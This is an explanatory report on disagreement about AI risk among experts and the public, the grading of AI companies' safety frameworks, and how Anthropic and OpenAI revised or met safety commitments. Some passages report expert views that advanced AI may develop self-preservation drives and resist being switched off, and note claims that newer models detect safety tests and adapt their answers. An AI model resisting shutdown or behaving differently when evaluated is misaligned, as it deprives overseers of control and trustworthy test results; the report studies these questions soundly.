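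The public also expected AI to have less impact than experts and superforecasters did. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average was 8.06 for experts, 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.25 for the public. Superforecasters had raised their estimate most, by 0.39, while the public's had hardly changed.

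The public expected AI to bring slower and smaller changes than experts did, and was also less hopeful about them. Among the public, 42% thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. This is hard to explain if the disagreement is mainly about timing, because someone who thinks AI will arrive later and change less might be expected to worry less about it.

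### How the gap compares with earlier surveys

The public was already more worried than experts in the first years after ChatGPT's release. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters to rate how likely 18 risks were and how much harm each would do. The risks included loss of privacy, financial instability, terrorists using AI to make weapons, and the collapse of civilisation.

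Voters rated the risks as both more likely and more harmful than experts did. The difference was larger for harm (a regression coefficient of 0.65) than for likelihood (0.31). Both groups thought existential risks were much less likely than most other risks but would do more damage. Voters also wanted slower AI development, while experts were more willing to maintain or increase the pace.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that disagreements about likelihood and harm need different remedies. People who disagree about whether terrorists could use AI to make a weapon should look at what would have to happen first, such as whether a model can give the necessary instructions. People who disagree about how many people the weapon would kill should look at what would happen after it was made. A safeguard that blocks the instructions may satisfy someone who worries that terrorists could make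 the weapon, but be of little interest to someone who thinks the weapon would be harmless.

The survey could not show which group was right. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that experts may play down risks they are helping to cause, or that vivid topics such as terrorism may lead voters to exaggerate the risks. Experts may also have been optimistic about AI before they chose to work in it.

Newer surveys still find the public more wary of AI than experts are, but they suggest that the public does not always expect AI to do more. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, academic experts thought AI developments more likely on average than the public did, and saw less risk and more benefit in them. The 71 developments included good ones, such as AI promoting innovation, whereas the 18 scenarios in the survey of US voters were all harmful. Experts seem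 to expect AI to do more in general but cause less harm.

Experts in the same study also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did when they rated the overall value of a development. Two people can therefore agree about what an AI system will do and still disagree about whether to build it. More technical evidence would not settle that disagreement, which is about how much risk to accept in return for a benefit.

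### What capable AI would do

People may disagree about AI's future because they expect advances at different times or because they expect different effects from them. The best evidence on which causes more disagreement comes from economics. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The researchers described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by 2030 and asked how likely each was. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator and can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

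They then asked for forecasts of economic growth, employment and other outcomes in 2030 and 2050, both overall and within each scenario. A simplified example with two scenarios and invented numbers shows how these forecasts can separate two sources of disagreement.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is slow | Growth if progress is rapid | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
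| Ana | 20% | 2% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Ben | 60% | 2% | 4% | 3.2% |
| Carla | 40% | 2% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| David | 40% | 2% | 7% | 4.0% |

Ana and Ben disagree only about how fast AI will improve, and their forecasts differ by 0.8 percentage points. Carla and David agree about the speed of progress but disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and their forecasts differ by 1.8 points. If it were proven that rapid progress was coming, Ana and Ben would both forecast 4%, while Carla's and David's forecasts would move further apart, to 2.5% and 7%.

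A variance decomposition estimates how much of the spread in a group's forecasts comes from each source of disagreement. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came mainly from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less from beliefs about the pace of progress. Economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, but varied more when they assumed rapid progress. Disagreement within each group was larger than the differences between groups, so a forecast may depend more on which economist one asks than on whether one asks an economist.

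The finding does not rule out timing as a cause of disagreement, because the scenarios only describe what AI can do in 2030. Two economists who both assume the rapid scenario can still expect different progress between 2030 and 2050, or disagree about how quickly companies will adopt the technology. The decomposition would count both disagreements as being about effects, although both are partly about timing.

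The date when an AI model first becomes dangerous could matter more for a security standard than for a forecast of employment in 2050. A model can change the economy only if many businesses use it, which may take decades, whereas a single thief could misuse stolen model weights immediately.

The groups' policy preferences differed even where their forecasts agreed. The median respondent in every group expected annual economic growth of 2.5%, but economists favoured targeted help, while the public supported both targeted help and broader measures. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4% supported universal basic income and only 13.7% supported a job guarantee. Menon and Zhang also found that forecasts with different dates did not change policy preferences. Together, the two studies give some evidence that opinions about these policies depend on something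 other than timing. Neither study covered safeguards on AI systems themselves.

### What AI experts believe about an off switch

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of AI. ("P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) Field asked how far they agreed with nine statements, one of which was about an off switch, perhaps the simplest safety measure for a future system: "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Of these experts, 35% agreed.

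Experts' answers were related to when they wanted AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that an off switch would always work averaged 3.4 among experts who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build it.

Field describes two clusters of beliefs among experts. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Other experts expect advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so they have less confidence in an off switch. A system pursuing any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

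This disagreement is about what future AI will be like, and it would remain even if everyone expected AGI in the same year. Expected timing was still relevant, since 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and that belief was correlated with others. But it was not among the five statements Field found most strongly linked.

The correlations do not show why experts hold these beliefs. Someone may want AGI soon because an off switch seems reliable, or may find reasons to trust the switch because they want AGI soon. Field found that 63% of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety research. Learning about such ideas may make people more worried, but people who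 are already worried also have more reason to read about them.

The sample makes it hard to know how widely the results apply. About one in ten of the people Field contacted responded. Safety researchers, who had the least confidence in the off switch, made up about 9% of the sample, so their average came from no more than about ten people. Most of them had taken part in the same fellowship.

Field also tried to change experts' minds by giving each of them one of four short texts: a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a warning about several technologies by Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 28 people, so the study could have detected only a very large difference between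 the effects of two texts. A few minutes of reading is also a weak test of whether better information would bring experts closer to agreement.

### How wording changes the answers

Some apparent disagreements about future AI come from how the questions are worded. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked researchers who have published machine learning papers when machines will outperform people. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 of them, asking some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

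Answers about very unlikely events can change even more depending on how the question is asked. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When the question instead asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

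*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports that the median member of the public saw a 60% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2100. Other members of the public were asked to name the year by which it was 90% likely, and their median answer was 2075. They couldn't answer "never", which probably made their forecasts earlier. AI researchers gave a lower probability when a question emphasised suffering, even though the survey's definition of subjective experience already included pain.

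| What the question was about | One wording | Another wording |
|---|---|---|
| When machines will outperform people (2023) | Every task: 2047 | Every occupation: 2116 |
| Human extinction by 2100 | As a percentage: 5% | As odds, with examples: 1 in 15 million |
| AI with subjective experience, according to the public | Chance by 2100: 60% | Year when it is 90% likely: 2075 |
| AI in 2100, according to AI researchers | Has subjective experience: 70% | Can suffer: 40% |

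These differences could easily change someone's opinion of a safeguard. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of extinction. If the risk were 5%, the measure would reduce it by 2.5 percentage points, which most people would think worth a great deal of money. If the risk were 1 in 15 million, the reduction would be 1 in 30 million. A person who gave different answers to the two versions could sincerely support an expensive safeguard in one survey and reject it in the other.

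The wording of a capability threshold may matter in the same way. Anthropic's threshold for a model that could replace its entire research staff sounds more like automating an occupation than performing a list of tasks. Readers may therefore expect the company to reach it later than if the policy listed the tasks, though nobody seems to have tested this.

People can also agree with statements that contradict each other. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 85% of the public wanted developers to introduce safeguards now, but 60% agreed that they should do so only once such systems exist or soon will, "but not before". Each person saw a random selection of the statements, so both percentages describe the same population. They add up to about 145%, so at least roughly 45% of the public would agree with both. Among AI researchers, the figures were 68% and 50%, which implies an overlap of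 at least about 18%. Many people may have read the second statement as a general endorsement of safeguards and missed the condition. A survey with only that statement could have made the public seem content to wait.

Predictions of other people's opinions can also be mistaken for probabilities. Researchers can use such predictions for questions without an objective answer, because they can later check what the panel decided. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panel members would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid and 28% would choose slow. The institute at first presented these figures as probabilities, and changed its report after critics objected.

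Two experts can both answer 23% and hold very different beliefs. One might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone on the panel would call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to do so. The other might be sure that progress will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. If a safeguard is needed only after dramatic progress, the first expert would see a fair chance of needing it, and the second almost none.

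Critics also objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as AI that could do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day. Anyone who expected less still had to choose it. A member of the research team replied that the team had asked only for the best match, and that some panel members thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

Not every change in wording has a large effect. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* compared forecasts from people who had named years with forecasts from people who had given probabilities, and found no significant difference in the dates at which they reached 50%. A survey is more convincing if it asks the same question in several ways and gets similar answers.

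### Whether to trust experts about a distant safeguard

Researchers have compared many of superforecasters' predictions with what happened, and found that they predict some events better than other people. Their record on AI is less impressive so far. When the 2026 survey opened, AI models could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long these tasks would be by the end of the year, and the median answers were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. All three groups seem to have expected slower progress, and expertise made little difference to their answers.

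One result is a weak test of forecasting ability, but it is much harder to check whether someone is right about the effect of a safeguard, because this requires comparing what happens with the safeguard to what would have happened without it. If a developer protects a dangerous model and no disaster follows, the safeguard may have worked, or nobody may have tried to misuse the model. Karger and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they asked people to predict how six policies would affect growth and employment. The United States will either adopt each policy or not, so nobody will observe both outcomes.

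Good forecasts of when a dangerous model will arrive also do little to settle disagreements about how well a safeguard would work. Suppose two experts agree that there is a 40% chance of a dangerous model by 2035, and that it would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. One thinks a safeguard would cut this risk by 60%, and the other by 10%. The first therefore expects the safeguard to reduce the overall chance of catastrophe by 2.4 percentage points, and the second by 0.4. If both learned that the model was certain to arrive, these figures would rise to 6 and 1, which still differ by a factor of six.

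Experts may also know about only part of the problem. An AI researcher can explain why a safeguard that works on a small model might fail on a larger one, and a security specialist can estimate what an attacker would need to steal the model's weights. But they may not know whether the company will still want to pay for the safeguard in five years. An expert's single rating of a promised safeguard may therefore combine an informed opinion about the technology with a guess about the company.

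It is reasonable to trust experts more when they explain how a safeguard could fail than when they estimate how much risk it will remove. Other people can examine a technical explanation and sometimes test it on current models. An estimate of risk reduction also depends on what the future system will be like, which the surveys show is what experts disagree about most. Averaging many experts' estimates would cancel out some individual errors, but not a mistake that most of them share.

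Researchers could find out whether anyone is good at judging safeguards by asking people to predict the results of tests on existing ones. Habryka's guess about how quickly a team could get past a model's safeguards was one such prediction. A single guess shows little about skill, but hundreds would show whether AI researchers, security specialists or superforecasters were the most accurate. Even the most accurate group might do worse on a model very different from those tested.

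## How evaluators assess safety plans for systems they cannot yet test

Evaluators who grade AI companies also have to judge safeguards for models that nobody has built. They can base these judgments only on what the developer has written and done so far: its capability thresholds, its plans, the people it has put in charge and its record of keeping earlier promises. For an existing model, they can also read test results, see how its safeguards hold up under attack, and look up the harm it has already done. Evaluators have used different criteria to turn this evidence into grades.

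### The AI Safety Index

The best-known grades are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the latest edition, published in July, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, and gave it to a panel of six academics and the founder of an advocacy group.

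Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). They judged companies against absolute standards, not against one another, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

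The table shows four of the domains. "Current harms" covers safety benchmarks, incidents and military use, and "risk assessment" covers the tests companies have run on their current flagship models. "Safety frameworks" covers published policies on severe risks. "Existential safety" covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
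|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D− | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | C− | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

No company did better on existential safety than on current harms. Each letter grade covers a range of points, so exact averages can't be calculated, but the nine companies averaged at least 1.28 points on current harms and less than 1.0 on existential safety. The gap also appeared earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, where the top three companies each got a D for existential safety and between C− and C+ for current harms.

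The five companies that have published a safety framework (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) all got at least as good a grade for it as for current harms, and three got a better one. The other four companies had no framework to grade. Safety frameworks are largely about future models, so these grades suggest that experts do not always think less of companies' plans for the future than of their present conduct.

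The existential safety grade is also only partly about plans, since just one of its four indicators is the company's strategy. The others are things a company can do today, such as controlling the models it has inside the company, doing its own safety research and supporting outside researchers. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies, which scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

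Some reviewers also objected to the research itself. One argued that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". How much detection helps depends on the rest of the plan. The objection is fair if a company has no plan for responding to the problems it detects, but a developer that detects a problem early can stop using the model.

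Evidence about present models affected the grades more directly. xAI failed on current harms, and reviewers criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. Alibaba Cloud benefited from better-than-expected benchmark results. For future models, reviewers credited Anthropic for its detailed thresholds and for having an officer responsible for its policy, and gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a little credit for having safety teams. They criticised the leading companies for weakening their promises to pause.

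The evidence is incomplete even for current models. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished testing only after a period of broad internal use.

Some of the grading also reflects the institute's own views. Companies get credit under information sharing for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, which makes some safeguards harder to enforce, but it could still publish a safety framework.

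### Scoring what companies have promised

Other evaluators look only at the frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what the policies of twelve companies have in common, without scoring them. In an early edition, which covered three policies, METR found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's safeguards were not good enough.

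A comparison like this shows that companies have addressed a subject, but it can count both a firm promise and a vague one as a "condition for halting". *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed seven criteria for telling such promises apart, each graded from A to F, but did not use the criteria to grade any company.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The researchers work or have worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They scored each criterion on a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 50% on one it addresses moderately well, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". On halting development,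 four companies got 50% and the other eight got 25% or less.

The table gives the results for the four equally weighted groups of criteria. The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision among the twelve companies for each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median company | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
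| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score (34%), just ahead of OpenAI (33%), and Cohere had the lowest (8%). Several of the weakest results concerned preparation for dangers that have not appeared yet:

- Nine companies got 0% for looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified, and none got more than 10%.
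- Every company got less than 25% for saying how much risk it would accept. None combined how bad a harm would be with how likely it was.
- The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%.
- No company got more than 10% for setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

It's hard to tell how much another team's scores would differ. One researcher scored three of the groups and a second scored governance. Two more then checked the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Because the final scores are a consensus, nobody can use them to calculate how often independent raters would agree. But Stelling and colleagues publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check any that look wrong. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual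 grades confidential.

The two evaluations rank the frameworks of the five companies they both cover in the same order, except that Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind and the institute's panel put Google DeepMind ahead. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent evaluations, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for that domain. AI Lab Watch, which also considers safety research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

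Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a process was present, not how good it was. A company could get a high score for a clear threshold that is set too high to catch a dangerous model, or for a firm promise that its own staff think is impossible to keep. A company also loses marks if it deliberately leaves its future safeguards open, as Karnofsky recommends, so the rubric is not neutral in the dispute over flexibility. Anthropic's score of 34% is for its May 2025 policy, before the company dropped its implied promise to pause.

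### One provision from threshold to consequence

OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets its "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself partly by the speed of progress. A model crosses the threshold if, for several months, it produces improvements as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024.

The table lists four questions about this provision. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's framework as a whole, so the scores are for the most closely related criteria.

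| Question | What OpenAI provides | Related score |
|---|---|---|
| How specific is the threshold? | A measurable speed of progress | 50% for describing thresholds |
| Is the safeguard defined? | Detailed security measures for the lower "High" level, but not for "Critical" | 10% for saying how much security is enough |
| Who decides? | Company leaders, with advice from a safety group; the board can reverse their decision | 75% for its decision procedure |
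| What follows if the safeguard is missing? | OpenAI halts further development | 50% for its policy on halting |

The threshold is unusually precise, but it could still be reached too late to serve as a warning. If the step from o1 to o3 would have taken 20 weeks at the 2024 pace, a model would have to produce an improvement of that size every four weeks for several months to cross the threshold. Anyone relying on this test alone would learn that the model had crossed it only after the model had helped create several generations of more capable models.

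The safeguard is the weakest part. OpenAI promises to halt development at this level but hasn't said how much security would be enough to resume, so it would also decide when the halt ends. Its leaders can act without the safety group and accept whatever risk remains. The framework also lets OpenAI take competitors' practices into account, which gives it a way out of its commitments.

The four scores average 46%, which is misleading because a good decision procedure raises the average even though the people following it would have no standard to apply. An evaluator who wants to know whether the provision would work should look at its lowest score first. OpenAI may add a standard when it rewrites the framework.

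### Making the case before the model exists

Some researchers want developers to defend a complete argument for a system's safety instead of being scored on separate criteria. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people.

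Safety cases for advanced AI usually rely on one of three arguments, which Stelling and colleagues summarise. An inability argument is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model could do it. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

A developer can support each argument about an existing model with tests, such as asking the model to carry out the dangerous task, paying people to attack the safeguards, or watching how the model behaves when it has a chance to do something forbidden. If the tests are poor, a reviewer can criticise them and ask for better ones.

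*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training, as well as to deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a training run. That requirement would go further than the processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which apply to models deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

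Before training, an inability argument has to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do, perhaps based on smaller models, and a control argument on safeguards tested only on earlier models. There is no behaviour yet to support an alignment argument. Reviewers can still check things like the security of the data centre, the schedule of tests during training, and whether anybody has the authority to stop the run. A convincing case would therefore probably make fewer claims about the finished model and argue instead that the developer will notice danger in time and stop training.

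Invented numbers show how much such a case can depend on a forecast. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance that a training run will produce a dangerous capability. Its tests have an 80% chance of detecting the capability, and if they do, staff have a 90% chance of stopping safely. The tests and staff would then contain the danger 72% of the time and fail 28% of the time, so the overall chance of an uncontained dangerous model is 28% of 10%, or 2.8%. If the chance of a dangerous capability is really 30%, that risk triples to 8.4%, even though the tests and staff are no worse. Once the model exists, the developer can test it and no longer has to rely on the forecast alone.

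Good results on today's models may not hold for later ones, because new abilities can create dangers that the old tests did not cover and attackers can find new methods. Newer models also increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to an OpenAI statement reported in a headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news page.

A safety case written before training needs revising as results come in. Google DeepMind once said it "will" update its safety cases through further attacks on its safeguards and new threat analysis. A later version of its framework says it "may" do so if it considers it necessary, and Stelling and colleagues lowered its score because of the change.

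If developers had to make the safety case before training, they would also have to provide proof when they have the least evidence. In Karnofsky's grey zone, a strict reviewer could refuse nearly every large training run, and a lenient one could approve them all based on a plausible forecast. The rule's effect would depend heavily on the reviewer's tolerance for uncertainty.

### What a low grade can mean

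Reviewers may give a low grade to a safety plan for an AI system that does not yet exist because they discount anything far in the future, because they hold the plan to a stricter standard, because the company has published too little, or because the plan is poor.

No evaluator here graded the same safeguard for both a present and a future model, so these grades cannot be used to measure how distance in time affects judgments. But they are evidence against the idea that reviewers mark down whatever concerns the future, because none of the five companies with safety frameworks got a lower grade for its framework than for current harms.

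A stricter standard for existential safety is harder to rule out. The index uses the same letters in every domain, but a D+ for existential safety and a B− for current harms measure different things, and nobody has shown that they are equally hard to earn. Controlling an AI system more capable than people may require more than doing well on a safety benchmark. Comparing companies within a domain is more reliable because the same standard applies to all of them.

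The Future of Life Institute says it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor strategy. For example, it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Some of its grades suggest that nondisclosure is not the only reason for low scores. Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey and still failed on existential safety, and Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety. This evidence is only suggestive, because a company can be open about its current models and keep its plans for later ones private. Stelling and colleagues' scoring cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy at all, because a company gets no credit for anything it does internally but leaves out of its framework.

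Comparing levels within a single framework gives the best evidence that the plans for higher levels are themselves less detailed. Anthropic's May 2025 policy described its second level of safeguards in detail, gave mostly general outcomes for the third, and set no security standard for the fourth. OpenAI described security measures for its High level but not for Critical. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, defined safeguards against misuse for three levels but not for its highest. Harsh marking cannot have produced these gaps, because each comparison uses the same company, document and rubric, and readers can see what text is missing.

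The gaps could still be reasonable. Evaluators cannot tell from the written plan alone whether a developer is sensibly waiting to choose safeguards until it understands the model, or has neglected the work because the model seemed far away.

Uncertainty about future AI is a much weaker excuse for poor governance than for poor risk analysis. Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% for having an executive responsible for risk, and seven scored 0% for internal audits. Banks and nuclear operators have long had such arrangements, and a company can appoint a risk officer or an auditor without knowing what its models will be able to do in 2030. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores are low because companies haven't adopted existing practices, whereas good methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may still have to be invented. Some companies may have auditors whom their frameworks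 don't mention, but they could correct that omission by adding a paragraph to the framework.

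## What developers did when their commitments came due

A written plan alone cannot show whether a developer had good reasons for leaving its future safeguards vague. The developer's actions when its commitments come due are better evidence, but there is little such evidence so far. The first frontier safety frameworks date from 2023, and their strictest provisions concern capabilities that models are only now approaching.

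Some commitments have a date, so anyone can see when they come due. An if-then commitment comes due when a model reaches a threshold, and the developer usually decides whether that has happened. The developer can also withdraw the commitment beforehand, which is different from breaking it but still leaves the public without the safeguard.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in less than three years. The table lists the changes that most affected the company's commitments, based on Anthropic's log of updates and on Williams and Freund.

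| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic will pause if it cannot put adequate safeguards in place, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A wider escape clause, and six months between rounds of capability tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two thresholds for AI that does AI research, in place of one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | A narrower security standard, which leaves out more kinds of insider |
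| 3.0 | February 2026 | No pause commitment, and measures for the next capability level only, instead of the next two |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer threshold for AI research, and a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | A right for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |

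The ninth, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

The first commitments to come due were minor. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had not always followed it exactly. It had finished one round of capability tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also omitted basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as asking it to reason step by step, so they might have underestimated what the model could do. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. It then doubled the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush the tests, which is a sensible reason, though the change also made the next deadline easier to meet.

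A bigger commitment came due in May 2025, 20 months after Anthropic published the first version of the policy. The company activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its tier of safeguards for models that could help people make weapons capable of mass killing. ASL-3 required protection against misuse and against theft of the model weights.

Seven months before that, Anthropic had published a non-binding description of what it was building. It planned four layers of protection against misuse: access rules that varied by customer, classifiers that screened requests and answers immediately, slower and closer monitoring, and a procedure for fixing new jailbreaks quickly. It also listed 17 kinds of security measure, including honeypots, which are decoys (here containing fake model weights) that reveal an intruder. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) says its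 current protections include the classifiers, the access rules and continual testing for jailbreaks. The company seems to have built most of the misuse protections it described.

Anthropic's record on security is less clear, because it narrowed its commitment before meeting it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, it changed a footnote in the policy. The standard had not required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider whom a state had compromised. Karnofsky considered protection against skilled insiders unrealistic in the time available, so a misjudgment of what was feasible explains the change fairly well. Competition may have contributed, because meeting the broader standard could have meant holding back a new model.

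### The pause that never came due

Anthropic made its commitment to pause in September 2023 and withdrew it 29 months later. It never declared that a model had crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, so the commitment never came due.

By then the commitment was probably much weaker, because Anthropic had widened the escape clause in October 2024. The original clause covered cases such as a developer so reckless that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. The wider clause also covered a rival with weaker safeguards, which is much more common. Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards under the wider clause, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

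Karnofsky's post contains a rare comparison of how staff at one company worked toward near and distant goals. He recalls that staff preparing for ASL-3 worked with urgency and focus, but lost both when they turned to ASL-4, whose goals were "daunting and abstract". This is the account of one insider, who led the rewriting of the policy, and it supports his decision to drop those goals.

If the account is accurate, it only partly fits construal level theory. The theory predicts that distant goals will seem abstract, as these did. But it also predicts that people will overlook how hard distant goals are, and the staff found these daunting while they were still some way off. The goals were also much harder, since employees generally took ASL-4 to mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. An easy goal at the same distance might have caused no trouble.

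Another commitment was close to coming due when Anthropic rewrote the policy. It required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The case would identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

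Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the duty to write an affirmative case. Karnofsky had been pushing for a new version for a year, although the timing looks convenient. Anthropic had meanwhile kept a promise it made when it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable frontier model. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced its assessment. That report covered some of the same topics as an affirmative case, but it didn't require anyone to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

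Anthropic promises in Version 3.0 to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, although it says it cannot guarantee how well they will work against future attackers. The new version kept every safeguard already in use but weakened the promises about later ones. This is what one would expect if promises about the distant future are unreliable, but Anthropic may also have kept the existing safeguards because it had already paid to build them and people would have noticed if it had switched them off.

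### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

An OpenAI model reached a level at which the company had promised to stop. Under the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, OpenAI rated the risk that remained after safeguards. It could release a model only if this risk was Medium or lower, and continue developing it only if the risk was High or lower. If OpenAI expected a model to reach Critical, it had to have safeguards ready to bring the risk down to High. It could still do work that made the model safer.

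The April 2025 version removed these ratings and set thresholds based on what a model could do. At the Critical level, OpenAI needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development as well as before release. It would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet this standard.

The threshold became relevant about 16 months later. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it said the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.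 Two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations. It had said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

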